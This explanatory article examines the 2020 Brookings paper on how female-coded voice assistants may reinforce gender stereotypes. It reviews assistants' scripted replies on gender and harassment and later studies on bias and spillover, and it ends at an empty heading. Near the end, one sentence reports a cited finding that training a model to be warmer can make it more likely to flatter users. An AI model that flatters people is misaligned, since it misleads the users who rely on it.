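# Caitlin Chin-Rothmann and Mishaela Robison on gender bias in AI voice assistants and bots

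## The 2020 paper and its argument

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud. Apple released Siri, the first mass-market one, in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant had followed by 2016. All four companies launched their assistants with a female-sounding default voice. By the late 2010s, researchers and journalists were asking whether so many obliging machines with women's voices might affect how people think about women.

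In November 2020, Caitlin Chin and Mishaela Robison published *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* with the Brookings Institution, a US policy research organization. They argued that the voices and scripted replies of these bots and assistants, and the mostly male teams behind them, all help to keep old stereotypes going, and they proposed remedies for companies and governments.

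Much of the paper's argument depends on humanization, Chin and Robison's term for giving a machine human traits such as a name, a voice or a personality. A product is female-coded when those traits lead users to perceive it as a woman, regardless of what its maker has scripted it to say about itself. Chin and Robison mostly write "female-sounding," but "female-coded" is a useful broader term because a name such as Alexa can have the same effect as a voice.

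The four assistants together held an estimated 92.4% of the US market for smartphone assistants. Chin and Robison also opened with a forecast that 8 billion voice assistants would be in use by 2023, more than one for every person alive. That forecast appears to have been too high. In December 2022, Glover's *Hey Siri, Do AI Voice Assistants Reinforce Gender Bias?* put the number at about 4.2 billion, though Chin and Robison's argument holds with the smaller figure too.

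### Authors, versions and funding

Chin was a research analyst at Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, where she worked on privacy, artificial intelligence, antitrust and broadband policy. The Georgetown Public Policy Review introduced her in *The State of the Privacy Debate* as a recent graduate of Georgetown's McCourt School. Robison was a research intern at the same center. She was interested in the intersection of psychology and social media manipulation, and had worked in psychology and communication labs at Stanford.

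Chin, now Chin-Rothmann, later moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another US policy research organization. There she wrote *Surveillance for Sale* (2023), about the dealings between American data brokers and government agencies. Brookings' page lists her as a fellow at CSIS, and Lawfare's page, under the name Caitlin Chin, lists her in CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, but neither page is dated.

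The paper is chapter 3 of *AI in the Age of Cyber-Disorder* (2020), a joint volume from Brookings and the Italian Institute for International Political Studies (ISPI), edited by Fabio Rugge. It is also on the Brookings website. Diego Latella's mailing-list notice dates the volume to November 23, 2020, and Encode Justice gives the same date for the web version. The chapter's subject is unusual for the book, which is mostly about conflict between states in cyberspace, surveillance by authoritarian governments and disinformation. In their introduction, the presidents of ISPI and Brookings, Giampiero Massolo and John R. Allen, wrote that Chin and Robison "demonstrate" that bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias. "Demonstrate" is a strong word here, because Chin and Robison tested how the machines replied but relied on other researchers for the effect on people.

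In its editor's note, Brookings treats the volume as the original, so the differences in the web text can reasonably be read as revisions. The print chapter describes authority as "associated with men," while the web text associates it with masculinity, so the stereotype concerns a set of traits rather than a group of people. The web text also adds that such norms are especially harmful to non-binary people because they reinforce the idea that gender is a strict binary. Several other edits strengthen the claims. The task of evaluating how assistants "depict" stereotypes about gender and jobs becomes one of evaluating how they "depict and reinforce" them, and businesses that "may benefit" from industry standards in print "would benefit" online. Another edit weakens a claim, changing the statement that concerns about AI "add to" historical inequalities to say that they "could add to" them.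 Both versions use the same evidence, but the print chapter has 74 footnotes and is better for tracing the source of a claim.

Brookings discloses that Microsoft supported its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, which ran the series that includes the paper. It also discloses general, unrestricted support from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. These donors include the makers of all four assistants. Brookings states that no donation influenced the findings and that the conclusions are Chin and Robison's alone. Chin had completed a Google Public Policy Fellowship before she joined Brookings. The front matter of the print volume lists different backers. The Italian foreign ministry supported the report, and ISPI produced it within a cybersecurity center that it promotes jointly with the defense company Leonardo.

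The text shows little sign of deference. Chin and Robison ask these same companies to publish the makeup of their AI teams and the market research behind their choice of voices. However, a reader cannot check whether they would have written something harsher for an institution with other donors.

### The argument step by step

The steps below are a rough reconstruction of Chin and Robison's argument, and some are much better supported than others.

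1. People treat talking machines socially. This rests wholly on cited work, above all the experiments that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass ran at Stanford in the 1990s. The authors add a 2017 survey by Google and Peerless Insights, in which 41% of users felt that their voice-activated speaker was like another person or a friend. They also cite Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar, who found in 2019 that users place assistants somewhere between human and object. Google sells such speakers, and Pradhan and colleagues studied older adults, so the two additions say less about users in general than the paper implies.

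2. Voice and name signal gender, even where the company has scripted a denial. Here the authors did some checking of their own. They asked each assistant about its gender, and they recorded which voices each company offered as of August 2020. Alexa's only universal voice sounded female, though customers could buy celebrity voices, some of them men's, for limited features. Cortana had gained a male-sounding voice but kept a female-sounding default. Siri had both kinds in 34 of its 41 language settings and defaulted to "female" in about 27 of those 34, US English included. Google had started to assign a voice at random and to name the options after colors. For the further claim, that a voice alone is enough to bring out stereotyped behavior in users, they relied on Nass and colleagues.

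3. Assistants both describe and prescribe norms. They reflect how a society already sees women and men, and they pass that view on to users. The support is again other people's: a UNESCO report of 2019, and the UCLA professor Safiya Noble, who called assistants "powerful socialization tools." The authors' second test, which repeated a journalist's check on how assistants answer sexual harassment, recorded the machines' half of the conversation only.

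4. The teams that build assistants shape the result. The authors quote the AI ethicist Josie Young, who holds that a human name, face or voice on a machine reflects the biases of the team behind it. They also draw on the Princeton professor Ruha Benjamin, who traced a Google Maps error (the software read Malcolm X aloud as "Malcolm Ten") to homogeneous teams. Neither of these compares an assistant from a mixed team with one from a mostly male team. Chin and Robison also concede that consumers themselves show gendered preferences for voices and robots, which means that a more diverse team might still face a market that asks for a woman's voice.

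5. So companies and governments should act, through industry standards, published data, and easier routes for women, transgender and non-binary people into technical education and careers. This is a judgment, and it is only as strong as the steps under it.

Chin-Rothmann and Robison themselves observed only which voices the products had and how those products replied. They had no data of their own for the third step of the argument, which gives the paper its title.

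### Four questions about gender

For their first test Chin and Robison asked Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant what their gender was, and whether they were a woman, a man or non-binary. They combined an open question with direct ones in order to learn what concepts the companies had programmed in, and they included the last so as to offer an option outside the traditional binary. The replies, which they published as Table A, came out like this:

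| Assistant | Asked its gender | Asked if a woman | Asked if a man | Asked if non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Denial, in one of three stock wordings | Same denials | Same denials | Same denials |
| Alexa | "As an AI, I don't have a gender" | "I'm not a woman, I'm an AI" | "I'm not a man, I'm an AI" | "Sorry, I'm not sure" |
| Cortana | "technically I'm a cloud of infinitesimal data computation" | Same reply | Same reply | No answer; offered to look the term up on Bing |
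| Google Assistant | "I don't have a gender" | Same reply | Same reply | Same reply |

None of the four assistants claimed a gender. Apple evidently chose to joke about it. In one reply, Siri said that animals and French nouns have genders, and in another it compared itself to cacti and certain species of fish. Google Assistant also displayed a follow-up question about why it had no gender, with the scripted reply that maybe this was because it was software and not a person.

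The authors read slightly more into the replies than is there. They write that Alexa and Cortana "added that they are AI," but Cortana's reply in their own table is closer to a dodge and mentions neither AI nor gender. Alexa and Cortana also had no real answer to the last question, about being non-binary. *Voice assistants have a gender bias problem*, Robison's later commentary for Brookings, leaves this out and says that all four assistants indicate on every question that they have no gender. The missing answer is probably the most telling thing in the table, because Amazon and Microsoft had apparently written replies for "woman" and "man" without thinking to write one for "non-binary."

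A test of this kind records scripted replies, so it is good evidence of what each company wanted its product to say in 2020. Compared with an older record, it is also evidence of change. In 2017 the journalist Leah Fessler, of Quartz, published a similar set of questions, and Alexa's reply to whether it was a woman was then "I'm female in character." Amazon dropped that line within three years, while Apple kept the one about cacti. Chin and Robison do not report how often they asked each question or on which devices, and a company can rewrite a reply overnight, so the table covers only the replies given in English at the time of the test.

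The table doesn't show what users believe. Someone who has heard an assistant speak in a woman's voice for a year may never ask about its gender, and may not be persuaded by the reply. Glover, who quoted the same stock answers two years later, called them technically accurate but added that they "may not seem all that truthful." Chin and Robison would agree, since they argue that a scripted denial does not undo the impression a voice makes. They mention the Yale researcher Brian Scassellati, who noticed that participants in his studies called genderless robots "he" or "she" although the researchers said "it." Chin and Robison make the same slip when they write that Cortana now responds to a harassing remark by reminding the user that "she is a piece of technology," and the slip supports their argument about as well as the table does.

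### Describing and prescribing

The paper's argument depends mostly on the distinction between a descriptive and a prescriptive role, and claims about each role need quite different evidence.

The descriptive half of Chin and Robison's argument is that assistants mirror existing norms, which they set out in their background section. Americans tend to see helpfulness and altruism as feminine traits, and leadership and authority as masculine ones. Women at work therefore face what researchers call the "tightrope effect." Colleagues expect them to show feminine qualities to be liked and masculine ones, such as assertiveness, to be promoted, but penalize them for showing the masculine ones. Women also volunteer for, and are asked to do, more of the administrative work that doesn't lead to promotion. An assistant that looks things up and keeps the calendar does this kind of work, so a female-sounding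 default closely matches the stereotype. Anyone can check this half of the argument by looking at the products. Robison's commentary also cites a 2016 study by Maxus in which personal-assistant bots were almost entirely female and bots for law or finance almost entirely male.

The prescriptive half of the argument is that assistants also teach those norms to the people who use them. In the body of the paper, Chin and Robison make this claim cautiously, while discussing programmed replies to harassment. They say that if Noble is right that the technology socializes people, then a positive or negative reply can reinforce the idea that a harassing comment is acceptable, or unacceptable, to say offline. A firm refusal might therefore do some good.

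Elsewhere the paper drops the condition. The first sentence of the recommendations refers to "the integration of human-like technology into society" in the print chapter, but to "the prescriptive nature of human-like technology" on the website. The website wording presents something that replies might do as a property of all human-like technology, including its voices. Chin-Rothmann and Robison found no new evidence between the two versions to justify this change.

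A reader can accept everything in the descriptive half of the paper and still doubt its argument. Robison acknowledges that female secretarial bots could be seen as merely reflecting who holds such jobs today, but she replies that giving the bot a gender still reinforces the gap. Testing that claim would require, at minimum, comparing people who use a female-coded assistant with similar people who use another kind or none, and measuring how each group then thinks of or treats actual women.

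## Whether female default voices reinforce stereotypes

When Chin and Robison checked the four big voice assistants for their 2020 Brookings paper, Alexa, Cortana and Siri still defaulted to a female voice for new American users, and only Google's assistant assigned a voice at random. For the wider market, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite a 2019 figure that around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice.

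The record on Google's default voice is not entirely clear. Only months after Chin and Robison's report, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) listed a female voice as Google Assistant's default in *Alexa, Google, Siri*. They worked in Edinburgh, while Chin and Robison worked in Washington, so the default may have differed by country.

Apple made the clearest change in March 2021, when it announced that new users would choose Siri's voice during set-up, as a UNESCO report had recommended two years earlier. Abercrombie and colleagues were unsure how much this would achieve, because users were used to a female Siri and the name is a Scandinavian woman's name. They also found no figures on how many people choose a male voice. Apple has since added Quinn, a Siri voice it meant to be gender-neutral.

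Female voices have remained common. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, described a woman's voice as the default for Siri, Alexa and Cortana, although Apple had already stopped making it Siri's default. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) said that most assistants still sounded female.

People seem to assume that text chatbots are male. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, cite research, including a paper on ChatGPT, in which people assumed an AI agent was male unless something marked it as female. If that also holds for voice assistants, a company that gives its assistant a female voice is adding a gender that users would not have assumed.

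### What each side believes

UNESCO's 2019 report, by Mark West, Rebecca Kraut and Han Ei Chew, went beyond voices. Its authors wrote that "nearly all of these assistants have been feminized," and they had names, speech patterns and personalities in mind as well. They concluded that such assistants encourage a view of women as submissive and compliant. Safiya Noble had argued in 2018 that the machines teach people, and children in particular, that women and girls are there to respond on demand. Ramona Vijeyarasa, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, has made a similar case about newer AI agents, according to InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*

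The argument that female default voices reinforce stereotypes is strongest when it is about repetition. An assistant responds to commands at any hour without a "please" or "thank you", and a child may hear thousands of these exchanges before meeting a secretary. Hearing a woman's voice paired with instant obedience so often is enough to reinforce the stereotype, even if nobody believes the machine is a woman.

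Companies defend female default voices by saying that customers like them, but the evidence on preference is mixed. Blakemore says the defaults exist because most people prefer a woman's voice. A company has to start with some voice, and it can fairly say that it gives people what they want and lets the rest change the setting. However, in a 2020 survey by Cercas Curry and colleagues, a majority said they would rather have a robotic or gender-neutral voice than a recognizably male or female one. Other researchers have found that people favor a masculine voice for information and a feminine one for social exchanges. Feuer (2026), in *Designed to Please*, found that men and women each placed more emotional trust in an AI of their own gender, which counts against the idea that one voice suits everybody.

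A deeper problem is that customers' preference for a voice doesn't show whether it does harm. People may like a woman's voice in a helping role because they already expect women to help, in which case the preference results from the stereotype. If companies published their market research, as Chin and Robison request, it would help show what customers prefer, but not how the voices affect them.

Skeptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the voices matter. People learn what to expect of women from their families, schools and workplaces, and asking a voice assistant for tomorrow's weather adds very little. In that case, the female voice reflects a bias without adding to it, and changing the voice would not reduce the bias. This position is reasonable. If it is correct, people should apply their stereotypes to machines, but using the machines should not change how people see women.

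Much of the debate conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people apply gender stereotypes to machines. The second is that they treat female-coded machines worse than male-coded ones. The third, which researchers call stereotype spillover, is that using such machines changes how people think of or treat real women and men. The verb "reinforce" in the title of Chin and Robison's paper is accurate only if spillover occurs.

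### Stereotypes about machines

Chin and Robison draw on a 1990s finding by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green that a voice alone can bring out stereotyped behavior. Later results are mixed. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) review studies in which people trusted a feminine voice more at home and a masculine one more in an office, but also a study of Siri that found no gender bias, whether people asked for facts or jokes.

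For their own experiment, Mahmood and Huang built a mock smart speaker, controlled by an experimenter behind a partition, and had 40 people each work through six shopping lists with six different assistants. The voices were feminine, masculine or gender-ambiguous. Each assistant made one planned mistake by confusing words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower," and then either apologized or offered a $10 credit. Mahmood and Huang predicted that the feminine voice would seem warmer and the masculine one more competent. Instead, participants rated the feminine voice slightly more competent, at 4.00 against 3.83 on a five-point scale, and did not find it significantly warmer. These results don't match the classic stereotype, but a competence gap that small, in a sample of 40 and among many comparisons, could easily be a fluke.

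Han and colleagues had a much larger sample, 2,505 people in two experiments, and registered their plans in advance. Participants solved a visual puzzle in online teams, and an "AI manager" then gave one player a bonus, supposedly for being the best but actually at random. In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager as "she," "he" or just "the manager." The manager's gender had no significant effect on ratings of fairness, trust, competence or leadership, and the sample was big enough to detect a fairly small one. An earlier study from the same group had found that people judged female AI managers who gave bad news more harshly, but this experiment did not find that bias again.

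In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a face instead of a description. Those who perceived the face as feminine rated the manager as more competent and trustworthy than those who perceived it as masculine. This difference explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, while winning or losing the bonus explained about 6 to 7%. The ratings may also have influenced how feminine the face seemed, rather than the reverse. Han and colleagues sorted the faces by how feminine each participant said they looked, and participants said this only after they knew who had won, so those pleased with the result may have remembered the face as more feminine.

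Neither of those experiments used a voice. For *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked 120 listeners in the United States and Canada to pick adjectives for ten voices from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech. Listeners more often chose submissive and sexual words for the female-coded voices, and dominant and positive words for the male-coded ones. ElevenLabs advertises six of the ten voices as flirtatious, so they don't represent everyday assistants well. But part of the gap remained when the flirtatious voices read a neutral passage, with sexual words making up 36% of the choices for the female voices and 18% for the male ones.

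The listeners may have just been describing what they heard. ElevenLabs' prompts describe all three flirtatious female voices as "breathy" and the male voices as "smooth." This is good evidence that the company built a stereotype into its product, which is what Chin and Robison mean by the descriptive role. It is weaker evidence that listeners already held the stereotype.

Together, these experiments show that the first claim is only sometimes true. People react to a machine's apparent gender, but how strongly they react depends on the cue, and in two of the experiments they favored the female-coded machine.

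### Treatment of female-coded machines

People's behavior supports Chin and Robison more than people's ratings do. In *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) studied how people cooperate with gender-labeled partners. Their 402 participants tended to exploit AI partners labeled female and distrust those labeled male, about as much as they did human partners with the same labels. According to Irish Tech News, they exploited the female-labeled AI even more than human partners labeled as women. The male label was a disadvantage too, so the labels changed the kind of treatment partners received as well as the degree. Yasseri also coauthored the manager experiments, where a written label made no difference. Perhaps people stereotype a partner they can exploit more readily than a boss who hands out a bonus.

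In a University of Limerick study published in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with several AI assistants, then divided real money between themselves and the assistant. Some assistants looked like a chatbot or a desk robot, while two were human-like figures called Johan and Johanna. Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, reports that Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan for the same work. Bhutia, in *AI Gender Bias*, reports instead that Johan received 10.25% more, which would mean Johanna received about 9.3% less. Participants said that the assistant's gender did not matter to them.

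That is probably the most striking of these results, but it comes from one pair of characters. People may have liked something about Johan's figure other than its gender, and only a repeat with several male and several female characters could rule that out. Participants also found Johanna less human-like than Johan, whereas Mahmood and Huang's participants found the feminine voice more human-like than the masculine one.

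Mahmood and Huang also watched how their shoppers behaved, and the assistant's voice often made no difference. Men talked over the assistant's mistake in about 20% of trials and women in about 10%, whatever the voice. But men smiled, laughed or otherwise reacted more when the feminine assistant apologized, averaging 1.47 such reactions against 0.61 for the masculine one. Mahmood and Huang interpret this as a preference for apologetic feminine assistants. That may be right, but the count includes head-shaking as well as nods, and reacting more to the feminine assistant isn't obviously treating it worse.

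### Spillover to real women

A person who underpays Johanna was already biased when they entered the office. The experiments above did not measure whether that person left more biased against women. Han and colleagues came close, because they asked participants to rate experienced male and female human managers, but they did so only before the game and so could not detect a change.

In *Do Voice Agents Affect People's Gender Stereotypes?* (2025), Steeds, Claudy, Cowan and Suri set out to measure spillover from gendered voice agents quantitatively. Han and colleagues cite the paper only for the point that people readily apply gendered expectations to AI in response to slight cues, which repeats the first claim and doesn't establish the third.

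Feuer looked for a change in stereotypes after people interacted with a flattering male- or female-coded AI, and did not find one. The thesis is subtitled "How Sycophantic AI Voices Reinforce Gendered Expectations," so the result went against Feuer's expectations, which makes it a little more credible. But this is undergraduate work, and Feuer concludes only that one brief interaction is unlikely to reinforce stereotypes. Noble's claim is about children and years of daily use, which a single session barely tests.

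Other findings are easy to mistake for spillover. Staloch (2022), in *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology*, reports that the psychologists Ashley Martin and Malia Mason found that gendered technology reinforces harmful stereotypes and makes people fonder of their devices. If those stereotypes are about the device, the finding repeats the first claim. It would show spillover only if people's views of women had also changed.

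*Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024) proposes a better design. Some people would work with a female agent acting as a personal assistant, and others with a female agent acting as a technical expert. Both groups would then talk to a human being, and the researcher would compare their attitudes and language. This would test the right thing, although still over minutes rather than years.

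Google may have unintentionally created the conditions for a longer test if it did assign female- and male-sounding voices to users at random in 2020. Researchers with access to those users could have compared the two groups' attitudes a year later, provided that most people kept the voice they first heard.

Women named Alexa report sexist abuse and harassment because they share a name with Amazon's assistant, as Abercrombie and colleagues note. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of harm to real women, since the product has apparently changed how people treat them. But the evidence consists of the women's own accounts, collected on a campaign website, and it doesn't show that Alexa's users think less of women in general.

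A female voice can also benefit women. *The Sound of Support* (Hwang and Won, 2024), an experiment with 178 people, found that women in mostly male teams contributed more when the team's voice agent sounded female. The effect was limited for people who had experienced severe marginalization. In mostly female teams, a male-sounding agent made the men more talkative but less focused on the task. Hwang and Won attribute these results to the agent working rather like a teammate of one's own gender. Their agent was a team member rather than a servant, which suggests that a machine's role may matter as much as its voice.

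Spillover remains a plausible hypothesis. The null result is too weak to refute it, and the positive evidence is either anecdotal or about something else.

### Neutral voices and other remedies

Listeners assign a gender even to voices designed without one, which makes genderless voices a difficult alternative to female ones. The best-known example is Q, which its makers presented as the first genderless voice. Abercrombie and colleagues cite research by Selina Sutton in which people classified ambiguous voices as either male or female. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* reports that listeners tended to hear Siri's Quinn voice as female, and that a woman's portrait on the screen strengthened that impression.

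Listeners can hear a voice designed to be gender-ambiguous as masculine. Mahmood and Huang made one by raising the pitch of a masculine voice. Sixteen pilot listeners rated it near the middle, at 3.25 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), but the 40 participants in the main study rated it 3.93. Those participants also found it more robotic than the feminine and masculine voices, and less warm than the feminine one. In an earlier study that Mahmood and Huang discuss, people trusted an ambiguous voice as much as a gendered one, but showed implicit biases similar to those they showed toward a feminine voice.

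Voice may not be the main cue. Abercrombie and colleagues collected about 39,000 English-language reviews and forum posts and counted the pronouns people used for each assistant.

| Assistant | Source | "She" or "her" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon reviews | 70.1% | 26.8% |
| Alexa | Google Play reviews | 76.5% | 20.4% |
| Alexa | Reddit | 74.7% | 19.9% |
| Siri | Reddit | 81.2% | 10.7% |
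| Google Assistant | Google Play reviews | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Google Assistant | Reddit | 11.2% | 80.5% |

Google Assistant is the exception, and it is also the only one of the three without a human name. Abercrombie and colleagues found that it had a female default voice and that its replies sounded more human than those of the other two, so they attribute the difference to the name. The comparison covers only three products, which differ in many ways, and the pronoun someone uses is a rough guide to what they believe. Still, it suggests that a company that changes an assistant's voice but keeps its human name leaves most of the gendering in place.

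They also mention the bolder option of making assistants in servile roles male by default. The BBC did something like this with its assistant, Beeb. A male default would break the link between women and obedience without requiring anyone to hear a voice as neutral, though nobody seems to have tested this properly.

Some designers doubt that a switch between male and female voices solves anything. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) describe an AI facilitator for live events that their team had given a male voice. A faculty member asked whether it could have a female one too. But if the two versions behave identically, users can only choose by gender, which means deciding whether they would rather hear a man or a woman in that job.

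Brennan and Cheong proposed a second character with its own personality, but they admit that a team that makes the female character warmer and more deferential has moved the stereotype from the voice into the behavior. They also cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to flatter, so the change might make the product worse as well.

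## How voice assistants answer sexual harassment

In February 2017, Quartz published Leah Fessler's test of how Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home (the speaker that runs Google Assistant) replied to sexual harassment. She worried that companies were normalizing such abuse by letting users direct it at female-coded machines without consequence.

Fessler based the remarks she made to the assistants on the Linguistic Society of America's definition of sexual harassment. These included questions about gender and sexuality, sexualized insults, comments on appearance, and demands for sex. She repeated each insult several times to see whether the replies varied or grew firmer. She then sorted the replies by whether the assistant evaded the remark, took it graciously or flirtatiously, objected to it, or failed to understand it.

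The assistants mostly evaded Fessler's remarks. Sometimes they thanked her or flirted, and they rarely objected. Google Home failed to understand most of what she said. Siri's first reply to "You're a bitch" was "I'd blush if I could," which UNESCO used as the title of its 2019 report. Alexa answered sexual insults with "Well, thanks for the feedback." Siri told Fessler to stop only after she had repeated a remark such as "You're sexy" eight times. Repeating "You are a giraffe" did not trigger that reply, so Apple had apparently written it for harassment and set the threshold very high.

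Some of the replies fit Fessler's criticism less well. Cortana answered a request for sex with "Nope," and Google Home said that rape is "never okay." A commenter on Why Evolution Is True's *Siri, Alexa, and other bots tested for feminist purity, fail miserably* (2017) also pointed out that the test lacked a useful comparison. Fessler did not report how the assistants answered other remarks they didn't understand, so Alexa's thanks may have been a stock answer to any complaint.

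MacDailyNews' *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to sexual harassment* (2017) quotes Fessler's follow-up, which reported that Amazon had created a "disengagement mode" for Alexa, with replies such as "I'm not going to respond to that." In 2018 more than 150,000 people signed a petition asking for firmer replies from Siri and Alexa.

### The 2020 repeat

In July 2020 Chin and Robison tried six of Fessler's phrases on the same four assistants. The table below gives the 24 results, some of them paraphrased, each with a letter for its kind of reply.

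| Remark | Siri | Cortana | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a bitch" | R: "I won't respond to that" | D: "Moving on" | D: dismissive noise | R: "Please don't talk to me that way" |
| "You're a slut" | R: "I won't respond to that" | D: "Moving on" | D: dismissive noise | R: "Please don't talk to me that way" |
| "You're hot" | D: offers other help | D: "I'm code" | D: dismissive noise | O: joke about its "smart A.I. look" |
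| "You're pretty" | D: offers other help | O: joke about beauty | O: "Thanks" | O: "Thanks" |
| "You're a naughty girl" | D: offers other help | O: doesn't understand | D: dismissive noise | O: looks up a Beyoncé song |
| "Can I have sex with you?" | R: "No" | R: "Nope" | D: dismissive noise | O: web search |

R stands for a refusal or objection, meaning the assistant says no, declines to respond or asks the user to stop. D stands for a dismissal, deflection or change of subject. O covers everything else: thanks, jokes, web searches and failures to understand. By this count, there are 6 refusals or objections, 11 dismissals and 7 other replies.

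Chin and Robison wrote in the Brookings paper that all four assistants had received a rewrite and now responded "in a more definitively negative manner." That is a fair description of the replies to the two insults, all eight of which are refusals or dismissals, but it fits the replies to compliments less well. None of the eight replies to "You're hot" and "You're pretty" is a refusal, and half are thanks or jokes. Cortana's and Google Assistant's replies to a request for sex had hardly become more negative either. Cortana's "Nope" had not changed since 2017, and Google Assistant had gone from not understanding the request to searching the web for it.

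The replies had still improved since 2017. That year, the only flat refusal among the replies to the same six phrases was Cortana's "Nope," although Siri also turned down sex with a joke and sometimes answered insults with "There's no need for that." Siri's reply to "You're a bitch" changed from "I'd blush if I could" to "I don't know how to respond to that" by 2019, and later to "I won't respond to that." By July 2020, only Alexa deflected abuse without saying "no," which Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project on gender in research and design, says of voice assistants in general.

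A second person could sort several of the replies differently. "I'm code" might count as a joke, and Google Assistant's remark about its look might count as a deflection. "You're pretty" may not be harassment, in which case "Thanks" is a good answer. Chin and Robison used few phrases, had no independent coder and, as with their questions about gender, did not report how many times they tried each phrase. The number of attempts matters because Fessler got her firmest reply from Siri only on the eighth.

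Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, had run a larger test in 2018, reported in *#MeToo*. They wrote 35 prompts based on what real users had said to a chatbot, and tried them on the four commercial assistants, older rule-based chatbots such as Eliza, and systems trained on data. They also included sex chatbots as a negative baseline. Two people sorted the 689 replies with substantial agreement, though both were Western women of similar ages.

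The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering by staying silent, running a search or saying they didn't know. But Siri usually told users off for sexualized insults. Fessler had found Siri flirtatious a year earlier, so either Apple had changed the replies in between or the two studies classified similar replies differently.

Cercas Curry and Rieser also trained their own system on conversations with the profanity filtered out. Some of its replies still came across as flirtatious, because an innocuous sentence can sound like flirting after a sexual remark. When asked about its breasts, for example, the system replied, "How about you ask me?"

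### How common sexual remarks are

Chin and Robison cite Robin Labs for the claim that at least 5% of inquiries to digital assistants are sexually explicit. The figure dates from 2016, when the company's chief executive, Ilya Eckstein, spoke to a reporter for the Quartz article *Virtual assistants spend much of their time fending off sexual harassment*. He was talking about the database of his own firm, which made a voice assistant for drivers, including truckers and cabbies.

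The claim became broader as people repeated it. In 2017, Fessler still linked it to the firm's database and added that Eckstein believed the true share was higher. By 2019, UNESCO was presenting it as at least 5% of interactions with voice assistants, according to The Next Web (2019). ISPR's *Even virtual assistants are sexually harassed* reports that Robin had held more than 100 million conversations, so the sample may have been large. But it came from one unusual product, and Eckstein had some reason to emphasize the demand because he saw a possible market for an assistant with a submissive, sexual personality.

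Better figures exist, although they measure different things:

- Cercas Curry and Rieser estimated that 4% of 360,000 conversations with their team's chatbot included a sexually explicit remark. In a later set of 600,000 conversations, about 5% included abuse, most of it sexual.
- Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, found something offensive in more than 10% of conversations with a chatbot that people reached through Alexa. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.
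- Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with text chatbots. They estimated that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of their messages, after correcting for false alarms. That figure includes attempts to bully a chatbot into breaking its rules.

Counting conversations usually gives a higher share than counting messages, because a single remark is enough for a long conversation to be counted. Most of these users also came to chat with or test a chatbot, rather than to set a timer. Eckstein's 5% is therefore plausible for some products, but there is no good public figure for everyday use of Siri or Alexa. Apple and Amazon could provide one from their own records.

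### Whether the replies matter

Chin and Robison claim that a voice assistant's reply to sexual harassment can teach users what is acceptable offline. Skeptics doubt this, arguing that a machine has no feelings to hurt and that most people who make sexual remarks to it are joking or testing it.

Tait (2016), in *Should we protect artificial intelligence from sexual harassment?*, pointed out that people had said the same things to SmarterChild, a chatbot of the 2000s that most of them took to be male. On this view, people are provoking a new toy whose gender may be irrelevant. However, De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2024), in *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?*, cite earlier research in which female chatbots attracted more sexual and verbal abuse than male ones. Tait still thought that developers should program a firm rebuff, so she mainly objected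 to how seriously people took the problem.

When a user harasses a voice assistant, the people at risk are women the user later talks to, and perhaps a child who overhears the exchange, so Chin and Robison's argument doesn't depend on the phone being a victim. A reader quoted on Why Evolution Is True compared abusing a phone to swearing at a kettle, but Siri, unlike a kettle, gives a reply that a company has chosen, and a coy one may suggest that the remark was fine. The risk remains when the user is joking, since people can learn what is acceptable from jokes.

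The skeptics' case is stronger when they ask for evidence of harm. In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) make this case best. They accept that a scripted reply can make abuse seem normal, especially when other people are listening, but they find little evidence that how people treat assistants affects how they treat other people. They cite a study in which people who abused robots were also more abusive on Twitter. The study's researchers attributed this to antisocial personalities, which may make such people rude to everyone.

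Li and colleagues recorded 13,276 offensive conversations with real users who reached their chatbot through Alexa, so Lima and Morisseau go too far in saying there is no direct evidence of people insulting assistants. They are right, though, that companies keep ordinary conversations private.

To support Chin and Robison, a study would have to give some households an assistant that objects to harassment and others one that plays along, then compare how the two groups treat women months later. Lima and Morisseau call for long-term research into whether abuse of assistants carries over to people, which suggests that little such research existed by 2025. The closest evidence they cite is a 2021 study by Winkle and colleagues, in which a robot's feminist behavior reduced gender bias in boys and made the robot more credible to girls. This is encouraging for Chin and Robison, but a robot presenting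 feminist views to children is quite different from a phone saying "No" to an adult.

### Which replies reduce abuse

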